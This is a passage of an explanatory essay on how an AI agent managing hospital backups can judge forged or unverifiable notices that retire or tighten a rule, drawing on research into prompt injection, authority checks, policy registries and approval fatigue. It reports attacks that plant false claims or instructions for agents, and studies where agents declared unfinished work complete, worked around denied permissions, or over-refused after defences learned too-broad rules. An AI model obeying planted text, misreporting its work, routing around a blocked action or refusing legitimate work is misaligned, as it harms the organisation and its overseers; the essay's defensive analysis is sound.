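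Kenneth Biba, a computer security researcher, formalized this idea in the 1970s. His integrity model assigns every program and file a level based on how much others can rely on it. In the strict version, a program may not read anything below its own level or write to anything above it. Suppose the hospital gives its policy register a high level and its wiki a low one. A program at the wiki's level can't write to the register, and a program at the register's level can't read the wiki, so neither can carry a false claim from the wiki to the register.

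An agent that researches rules can't work under the strict version, because it has to read low-level pages. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything but then drops to the level of the least reliable thing it has read. The hospital's agent could read the wiki, but it would then lose the right to delete backups. The trust levels that Ouyang and Hou attach to an agent's memories work much the same way. The drawback is that an agent that reads widely soon loses most of its rights.

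In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a permissions problem called the confused deputy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

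The hospital's agent is in the compiler's position, since it has permission to delete backups and the person who edited the wiki does not. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) use the same term in *KAIROS* for an agent that follows planted instructions while staying within its permissions. An agent misled by a false retirement notice is slightly different, because it is still trying to serve the hospital but is reasoning from a false premise.

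### Who may make claims about a rule

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied false premises of this kind in *Standing, Not Truth*. Their agents had to choose between two software packages. In each of 72 cases, the publisher of one package had added a false sentence about the rival to its own package's description, for example that the rival was no longer developed and this package was its successor. The publisher gave the agents no instructions and did not break into any system.

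In one test, all 72 attacks worked. When the package had a valid signature, 69 still worked, and all 72 worked when the software labelled each description with its publisher's name. But when the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43 of 72 cases.

The researchers' defence doesn't try to judge whether a claim is true. It asks whether the speaker is entitled to make it. If s is the speaker, u is what the claim is about and p is the type of claim, the software accepts the claim only if

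s = u, or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p),

where AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties that the platform has appointed to make claims of that type. A publisher may describe its own package but may not announce that someone else's is obsolete. When the software removed sentences that failed this test, it stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. A language model has to find the claims in ordinary prose, however, and it can miss some.

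The experiment involved choosing packages, so it applies to rules only by analogy. For the claim "this rule is retired", the hospital could put only the head of data protection in AUTHORITY(p). A storage engineer could still supply facts about the storage system, but could not retire the rule. The hospital would also have to drop the s = u condition for claims about authority, because otherwise the software could accept a page's own text as proof that the page is official policy.

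### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from developers and then from users. Web pages, attachments and search results have no authority by default, and a model should treat any instructions in them as information. A later message can replace an instruction only if the message ranks at least as high. If the restore-test rule is in the hospital's developer instructions, the hospital can retire it by changing those instructions, but text on a wiki page has no authority to retire it.

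Developers and users can give a document their authority. If a developer tells an agent to follow whatever policies it finds on a wiki, anyone who can edit the wiki can instruct the agent with the developer's authority. Users can also do this implicitly, for example by asking a coding assistant to work on a project whose files contain instructions. OpenAI tells models to consider how trustworthy the file is, and to ask before following an instruction that the user may have intended but that could have serious side effects.

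One of OpenAI's examples resembles the hospital's problem. A user asks an assistant to apply the IT department's new procedures from an internal wiki, where an attacker has added steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The assistant should notice that these steps contradict normal security practice and ask the user to confirm them. A notice that an expensive test ended after a storage migration would look much less strange, so a model that relies on noticing oddities might accept it.

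These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries mention no change to the treatment of untrusted text, although both revisions included other small edits. OpenAI acknowledged in the October version that its models did not yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take them into account as information but not obey them. If another agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody gave approval. By the same reasoning, a retirement notice on a wiki is at most a report that somebody retired the rule.

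### A registry outside the conversation

A model that has learned these principles may still fail to apply them. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the software surrounding the model apply them instead. The organisation keeps its rules in a trusted registry, separate from anything the agent reads while it works. Each entry records who issued the rule, which actions and objects it covers, its conditions, and the evidence needed to satisfy them.

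The software labels every piece of text by the channel it came through, such as the registry, a trusted tool or an outside document. The wording has no effect on the label, so a wiki page headed "System policy" is still labeled as an untrusted document. A classifier may help select relevant text, but it can't turn text into a rule. Before the model acts, the software gives it every registry rule that might apply. When the model proposes an action, a separate program checks the action against the registry.

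The design also protects rules that an agent's software might otherwise cut, or weaken in a summary, to make room for conversation and search results. Santos-Grueiro measured such losses by replaying records of real agent runs while raising the pressure on space, defined as

ρ = length of the other material ÷ space available for it.

At ρ = 1, the other material exactly fills its space. In one AutoGen setup that cut old text to stay within a limit, rules stored as ordinary conversation survived in 15% of cases at ρ = 0.5 and in none from 0.75 upward. Rules stored in the protected system instructions always survived. An OpenHands setup that summarised old text preserved the rules up to ρ = 0.75 but weakened them every time from 1 upward. In the original runs, ρ never exceeded 0.113, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice.

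In a further test, the rule was missing or damaged in 20 of 90 trials, but the models never proposed a forbidden action. Their tool descriptions still contained hints about the rule, which may have helped.

Santos-Grueiro found no measured advantage for the full design over a much simpler one, in which the software repeats the exact text of every active rule and stops if they don't all fit. Without that check, the software ran the model with rules missing in 25 of 48 overloaded cases, and adding the check made it stop in all 25. The hospital has only a handful of backup rules, which would fit easily, so it could start with the simpler design.

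### Right action, wrong record

An agent can do the right thing while relying on a record that has no authority. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) tested this with five invented workplace decisions and 13 records, which included drafts, expired waivers, research notes and exceptions for other cases. For each decision, the small model Phi-4 received the four best-matching records, labelled with authority and status, and instructions to reject drafts, expired waivers and the other unsuitable types. Salas ran each decision three times.

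The model chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in 6 of them it cited records that didn't govern the decision. For a harmless change to the theme of an internal tool, it cited a branding standard for public material and an exception that didn't apply. For an unresolved proposal involving biometric data, it cited a research note. It made the same mistakes each time. The search had found the governing policy in every case where one existed.

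If the hospital tested only whether its agent deleted the right backups, it would miss this problem. Suppose the head of data protection has retired restore tests for training videos, and the agent deletes a video backup after citing a draft that would retire the tests for all backups. The deletion is correct, but the same draft could lead the agent to delete patient records next time.

Salas compared this with a system called MATRIX, in which the model first judged which records applied, and the software then stored its choices and linked them to later work. The model made no citation errors in 15 runs when it decided whether a case needed this step, but wrongly accepted an irrelevant exception in 2 of 15 when the software required the step every time. These versions used about 20% and 37% more model calls in total, respectively. The experiment can't show whether the improvement came from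 the stored record or the extra judging step.

MATRIX also keeps evidence that work is complete. In another test, an agent set up a new vendor and declared the job finished all three times, although one item lacked the required proof. MATRIX kept the job open until it received valid proof. For restore tests, the hospital could likewise require the test software's own result instead of the agent's statement that it ran the test.

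When a privacy policy changed during the vendor task, MATRIX repeated only 3 of 18 tasks across three runs because it had recorded which tasks depended on the policy. The comparison system repeated all 18, and both finished with the work up to date. If a hospital discovered a false notice, staff could use a similar record to quickly find every deletion that relied on the notice.

### A check that blocked all the complete records

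Salas also tested a fixed check for missing authority. If a decision required a certain type of policy and none was present, the software referred the case to someone else, whatever the model had proposed. In 12 runs where the required policy was missing, Phi-4 never proposed a referral, and the check forced one every time. It raised no false alarms in 120 runs with complete records. However, Salas had written all the records and added the runs with complete records after seeing the earlier results.

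The check did much worse on new material. Separate model sessions, without access to the check, wrote 30 new sets of records, and other sessions judged whether each set was complete. The check blocked all 30 sets, 23 of them incomplete and seven complete, so its 77% accuracy was just the share of sets that were incomplete.

Seven is a small sample, but a check that wrongly blocked only half of complete sets would block seven in a row less than 1% of the time. Salas later tried to repair the check by allowing for differences in meaning and wording. On an expanded collection, the revised check still blocked 17 of 20 complete sets.

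The full set of tests was small, and Salas wrote most of the cases. The tests show that software can reliably enforce a badly designed requirement. The hospital could make a similar mistake by requiring a field called "policy owner" when one department's genuine notices use "approved by". It should try its check on real notices from several departments before letting it block anything.

### Authority that disappears in a summary

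Even if the agent finds the right record, a summary may leave out the details that gave the record its authority. Salas tested this with a 25,254-token history that included two corrections and a model that had room for only 6,144 tokens. The model received either a summary or an extract from a structured ledger, and had to recover exactly the records behind the second correction. Every version of the test used the same model for this task and changed only the summary.

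| Summary the model received | Correct with the summary | Correct with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 800 tokens, written by a frontier model | 1 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 800 tokens, written by a smaller model | 7 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 400 tokens, written by a smaller model | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

A version of the ledger extract in ordinary prose also scored 40 out of 40, so the format made no difference. Length may have mattered more, since the extract was about 5,579 tokens, roughly seven times as long as the longer summaries. When the history was short enough to fit, the model did equally well without the ledger. In another of Salas's tests, a summary preserved the current state correctly.

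The hospital's agent could store only the rule's number and look up the rest in the register before each deletion, instead of carrying thousands of tokens about one notice from task to task. If a summary omitted the number, the software could find the rule from the type of action.

### A check for the backup rule

The hospital could give the restore-test rule a register entry with four main fields. Any retirement, even a partial one, would have to satisfy all four.

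| Field | Requirement for a retirement | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of data protection made the decision | A storage engineer's sincere but unauthorised notice |
| Permitted source | The notice is in the policy register | A wiki page, a ticket comment or the agent's own March note |
| Scope | The notice lists the backup collections it covers | Use of the training-video notice to delete patient records |
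| Expiry | The notice has an end date that hasn't passed | Reuse of the one-month suspension from 2024 |

The best place for this check is in the tool that deletes backups, because a false page may have already convinced the agent. The tool would delete old backup b at time t only if

the replacement for b has passed a restore test, or the register contains a notice N with the right owner, b ∈ scope(N) and start(N) ≤ t < end(N).

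Suppose the agent believes the forged wiki page and tries to delete a backup of patient records. The tool finds no restore test and no matching notice in the register, so it refuses. If the agent then cites the genuine notice for training videos, the tool refuses again because the backup is outside that notice's scope. These checks also remove the confused deputy problem for deletions, because the agent no longer has a general permission to delete that a wiki editor can exploit.

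The tool has to get the backup's category from a source the agent can't change. Otherwise, an agent that relabelled patient records as training videos could satisfy the scope condition. An attacker who can change the owner field doesn't need to forge a notice, so changing an owner should require approval from someone more senior. The signature and version checks can help protect the register itself.

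The expiry date should apply to the retirement, not to the rule. If the hospital forgets to renew a retirement, the rule applies again and the hospital runs some unnecessary tests. If the rule itself expired when nobody renewed it, the agent could start deleting untested backups without anyone having decided to allow that. OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly requires a time limit on any permission for a model to work independently, after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new one. The head of data protection could still retire a rule permanently, either by renewing the retirement periodically or by removing the rule from the register.

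### When nobody recorded an owner

Many organisations never write down who owns a rule, which is a problem for this check. At GitLab, nobody was responsible for testing restores, so a company in that position would have had no name to put in the owner field. The check would then reject both genuine and false notices, and the hospital would keep paying $1,000 per test even if the tests had become pointless. Staff whom the check repeatedly blocked might also look for ways around it.

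An agent's default rules, though, are in its instructions, which somebody already controls. Until the hospital names a proper owner for a rule, it can let only that person retire the rule, and only by changing the instructions. This requires no new register, but the agent must not be able to edit the instructions itself. In Shmueli's tests, some agents added a stranger's requirement to their project's standing guidelines.

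The person who controls the instructions may know little about backups and could remove the rule carelessly. The hospital should therefore name proper owners for its rules, starting with those that prevent irreversible harm. If settling who owns the restore-test rule took two days of staff time and cost $1,000 in total, that would be no more than the cost of one test. The same effort would make little sense for a rule about file names. Each rule should belong to a post with a deputy, so that it still has an owner when someone leaves or goes on holiday.

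The objection is harder to answer when several departments believe they own a rule. The storage team pays for the restore tests, the head of data protection answers for lost records, and doctors need those records to treat patients. To name one owner in the register, the hospital would have to settle a disagreement it may have avoided for years. The hospital could instead require all three to approve a retirement, which would make forgery harder, but any one of them could then keep an obsolete rule in force indefinitely.

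## What should the agent do when it cannot verify a record?

Suppose the hospital's head of data protection owns the restore-test rule, but the agent can't tell whether the March notice retiring the rule is real. Somebody posted the notice on the wiki from a shared account, and the policy register doesn't mention it. The agent can keep following the rule, take a smaller or reversible step, ask the owner, or stop the task.

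### Four options for one old backup

Keeping the rule makes sense when following it is affordable and harmless. The agent runs the restore test and deletes the old backup if the new one passes. It can do this without first verifying the notice, though the hospital will have wasted $1,000 if the notice was genuine.

When a full restore is slow or expensive, the agent can run a smaller test first. Restoring 100 randomly chosen files might cost $20, and it would have exposed GitLab's empty storage bucket immediately. A sample that size has an 87% chance of including at least one damaged file if 2% of the files are damaged, but only a 1% chance if one in 10,000 is. The rule requires a full restore, so the agent still can't delete anything after a clean sample. If any sampled file is missing or damaged, the agent should keep the old backup and alert someone.

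The agent could also leave the old backup in place for another month, but it will learn nothing more in that time unless someone tests the new backup or answers its question. Moving the old backup to cheaper storage may not be fully reversible, because software often moves a file by copying it and deleting the original.

Asking the owner is most useful when the answer will apply to many later decisions and can arrive before the delay does harm. Stopping the task makes sense when even following the rule could cause damage, for example if the backups' labels don't match their contents and the agent can't tell which one is old. But if the disks fill up while the agent waits, tonight's backup will fail, so an agent that stops should tell someone that it has stopped and when the space will run out.

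In the earlier example, the notice left a 17% chance that the rule was still needed, above the 10% threshold for overriding it. Suppose asking the owner takes $50 of staff time, and the owner always recognises a genuine retirement. The average costs for one backup, including possible losses, are then roughly:

| Action | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Delete without a test | $1,740 |
| Run the restore test | $1,000 |
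| Ask an owner who catches every false notice | $220 |
| Ask an owner who catches half of them | $1,010 |
| Ask an owner who approves everything | $1,790 |

The $220 is the $50 for asking the owner plus the expected cost of a test, which the hospital has a 17% chance of paying for. Asking is easily the best choice if the owner is careful but the worst if the owner approves everything, because the hospital then pays for the question and still loses the rule's protection.

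### Reaching the owner through a separate channel

A forged notice can include a phone number or email address for questions. If the agent uses it, the attacker will confirm that the notice is genuine.

Companies have the same problem with payment fraud by email, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and asks an employee to pay into a new account. The FBI advises people to confirm any change of account number or payment procedure with the person who supposedly requested it, in person or by phone. It tells them to look up the phone number themselves instead of using one from a possible scammer, and to be especially wary if the sender presses them to act quickly.

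The hospital's agent should likewise take the owner's contact details from its instructions or the policy register, which a wiki editor can't change. Its memory is a poor source for them, because a planted email may have left a false address there, as in the tests by Torres and colleagues.

If the agent accepts an email from the owner saying "yes, we retired it", an attacker only has to fake that email. It is safer for the head of data protection to record the retirement in the register, where the agent can look it up. The agent can also check some claims of urgency itself. For example, if the notice warns that the disks will be full by Friday, the agent can measure the free space.

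### What to put in the request

A useful request might read:

> A wiki page from March says the restore test ended after the storage migration. I can't confirm who wrote it, and the policy register still lists the rule. Each test costs $1,000. If I skip the test and the new backup is faulty, we could permanently lose patient records. Keeping the old backup for another week costs about $40. Did you retire this rule and, if so, for which backups? I will keep running the test until the register changes.

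This tells the owner where the claim came from, that it is unverified, the downside of waiting, and what the hospital could lose. It also asks what the owner did, which is harder to answer without thinking than "Approve deletion?"

Approval prompts often leave out the consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found prompts that showed users a command but not its effect on their files. Approving a routine-looking command to run a script, for example, could authorise whatever code the script contained. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

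The agent can also mislead the owner by adding accurate internal details to a false claim in its summary, as agents did when Pasquini and colleagues attacked them. The agent should link to the original page and separate the notice's claims from what it has checked.

Even a careful owner may not know firsthand whether the rule was retired. If a predecessor supposedly retired it, the current head of data protection might search the wiki, find the same forged page and confirm the claim. That confirmation adds no evidence, so the owner should look for something the wiki editor couldn't have written, such as signed meeting minutes that record the decision.

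### When reviewers stop reading

People who receive many approval requests tend to examine them less carefully, which is known as approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns that repeated approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. If the head of data protection has approved ten requests in a row, the agent shouldn't infer general permission.

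According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have told US officials that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause it deliberately. An attacker could plant dozens of harmless but doubtful notices in the hospital's wiki, wait for the agent to ask about each one, and then add the harmful one.

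Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had approved actions automatically. Some had chosen a mode that never asks for approval because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model to argue that a system can be less safe if it asks for human review more often, because the reviewer tires. Suppose the head of data protection catches 90% of forgeries when the agent sends five requests a day, but 10% when it sends 500. If the five riskiest requests contain 60% of the forgeries, sending only those stops 54% of all forgeries, while sending all 500 stops 10%. These figures are invented, and the paper's results come from modelling, not from a study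 of human reviewers.

Asking users for approval less often may not be enough to prevent an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote standing rules that decided when the agent had to ask them. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task than participants in the comparison groups, but approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. These figures don't give an approval rate because they exclude actions that people blocked. The groups also saw different prompts, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

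The *Singapore Consensus* says Microsoft favours sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. The backup question is both higher-impact and uncertain, so the agent could ask once about the rule, rather than once per backup, and keep running tests until it gets an answer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers who have the expertise to judge the request and don't benefit from approving it. That rules out the storage team, which pays for the restore tests. The paper also suggests moving reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue, so the hospital could have the owner and a deputy take turns.

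### The cost of always refusing

An agent that ignores every retirement notice it can't verify would avoid all these difficulties, but it would also reject genuine notices. In the earlier example, 450 of the 545 notices were genuine. If the rule is obsolete, the hospital's next 300 restore tests will waste $300,000. Staff who see an agent repeatedly reject genuine notices may also switch off its checks.

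Software that checks an agent's actions can cause the same trouble. In a new test, Salas's authority check blocked every complete set of records. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested a checker that uses a second language model to review the agent's actions, given the company's policy and the full conversation. When the checker blocks an action, it tells the agent what is missing. For example, if the agent tries to book a flight before the customer has confirmed the details, the checker tells it to ask for confirmation.

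The researchers compared this with ToolGuard, a set of fixed code checks that can't access the conversation. Of the 50 simulated airline tasks, 24 required a refusal and 26 required an action. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed correctly in all four trials.

| Agent's model | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
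| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With Sonnet, ToolGuard raised reliable refusals from 23 to 24 but cut reliable actions from 13 to 5. PolicyGuard achieved 24 refusals and 15 actions. With so few tasks, the gains for individual models are uncertain, but the combined results support an overall improvement. When a simpler version of PolicyGuard had no access to the conversation, all 104 attempts at the required actions failed.

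These agents had to follow a policy, not decide whether it had lapsed, so the result applies to the hospital by analogy. If the agent tries to delete an untested backup, the deletion tool could return a message that deletion requires either a passed restore test or a retirement recorded in the register. The agent could then run the test or contact the owner, and would have less reason to keep retrying.

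### A defence that learned to refuse too much

An attacker may want the agent to refuse. Noor and Jiang's forged receipts failed to fool a judge model, but in the same study they had more success by giving the defence a real attack to learn from. They hid an instruction in text that an agent read while working in a simulated workplace chat system. The agent obeyed and added an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly recognised the harm, but the defence then wrote a rule broad enough to block legitimate requests to add or invite people.

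Before this attack, an agent running on a Nemotron model completed all 50 legitimate requests of this kind across ten runs. After a single planted episode, it completed 18 of 50. Its performance on unrelated tasks didn't change. The original attack failed in all 60 further attempts, so an operator who counted only blocked attacks would have thought the defence was working perfectly.

The researchers tried two remedies. One gave the model that writes the rules a similar but harmless request alongside the attack, to show it what to keep allowing. The other tested each new rule before saving it. A model generated eight legitimate requests of the same type, and the software checked whether the rule would block them and whether it lacked any condition on who made the request. If the rule was too broad, the model had up to two chances to narrow it. The table shows the share of legitimate requests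 that the agents completed.

| Agent's model | After the attack | With a harmless example | With the test for broad rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 52% | 82% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The Nemotron figure after the attack is 52% here instead of 36% because these runs came from a separate batch. The original attack still failed every time, but neither remedy restored the 100% success rate from before the attack. The test for broad rules left 15 proposed rules unchanged, narrowed nine and failed to narrow one. Even under well-written rules, the agent still refused some requests because it was too cautious about those that resembled the attack.

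Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted the planted instruction, so the defence had no harmful episode to learn from. But Noor and Jiang found that the judge sometimes misclassified legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague, as harmful. A defence could learn an overly strict rule from such a mistake even without an attacker.

### Forged reasons for a stricter rule

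The overly strict rule in that study came from a real attack, not a false document. Xiao's experiment, in which planted warnings stopped agents from doing legitimate work, is better evidence about false documents.

In the hospital, an attacker could forge an incident report claiming that a backup had passed its restore test and later proved unreadable. The report might recommend three tests per backup, which would raise the cost from $1,000 to $3,000. The attacker could do more damage by forging an order for the agent to stop all deletions during a supposed investigation. The disks would fill, new backups would fail, and the hospital might have no recent copy of its records when the attacker demanded a ransom.

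A permanent tightening of the rule should therefore need the owner's approval, just as a retirement does. A short pause usually does little harm, so it doesn't need approval. If the disks have room for another month, the agent can stop deleting for a week while it asks the owner about the warning. If nobody confirms the warning by then, the agent can return to the existing rule and keep running restore tests before deletions. The one-week limit should apply to the total length of the pause, or the attacker could extend it by posting a new warning every week.

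### Failing the task or working around the rule

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models on 14 September 2026. Under the draft, a model must fail a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code, according to Hennis (2026) in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. Files, web pages and tool outputs have no authority by default, much as in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide models from 2027.

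The case for this approach is that an agent willing to break a rule for a good enough reason gives attackers an incentive to invent such a reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when they are denied permission. If the deletion tool blocks the request, the hospital's agent might shorten the backup's storage period and let the backup expire, which also deletes it.

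But following an obsolete rule can destroy data as well as cost money. Suppose the restore test copies files to a spare server that has held live patient records since the migration. Running the test would overwrite those records, but working around the rule might delete the last good backup. The agent should do neither and contact the owner.

Under Microsoft's draft, the agent can refuse to delete the backup and still report that the rule looks out of date. The draft ranks the code first, the policies of the organisation using the model second and users' preferences third. As Hennis describes it, the requirement to fail protects the code, while the restore-test rule is the hospital's own policy, which it can change whenever it likes. If the agent fails silently, the hospital may not review the rule and could keep paying for tests it no longer needs.
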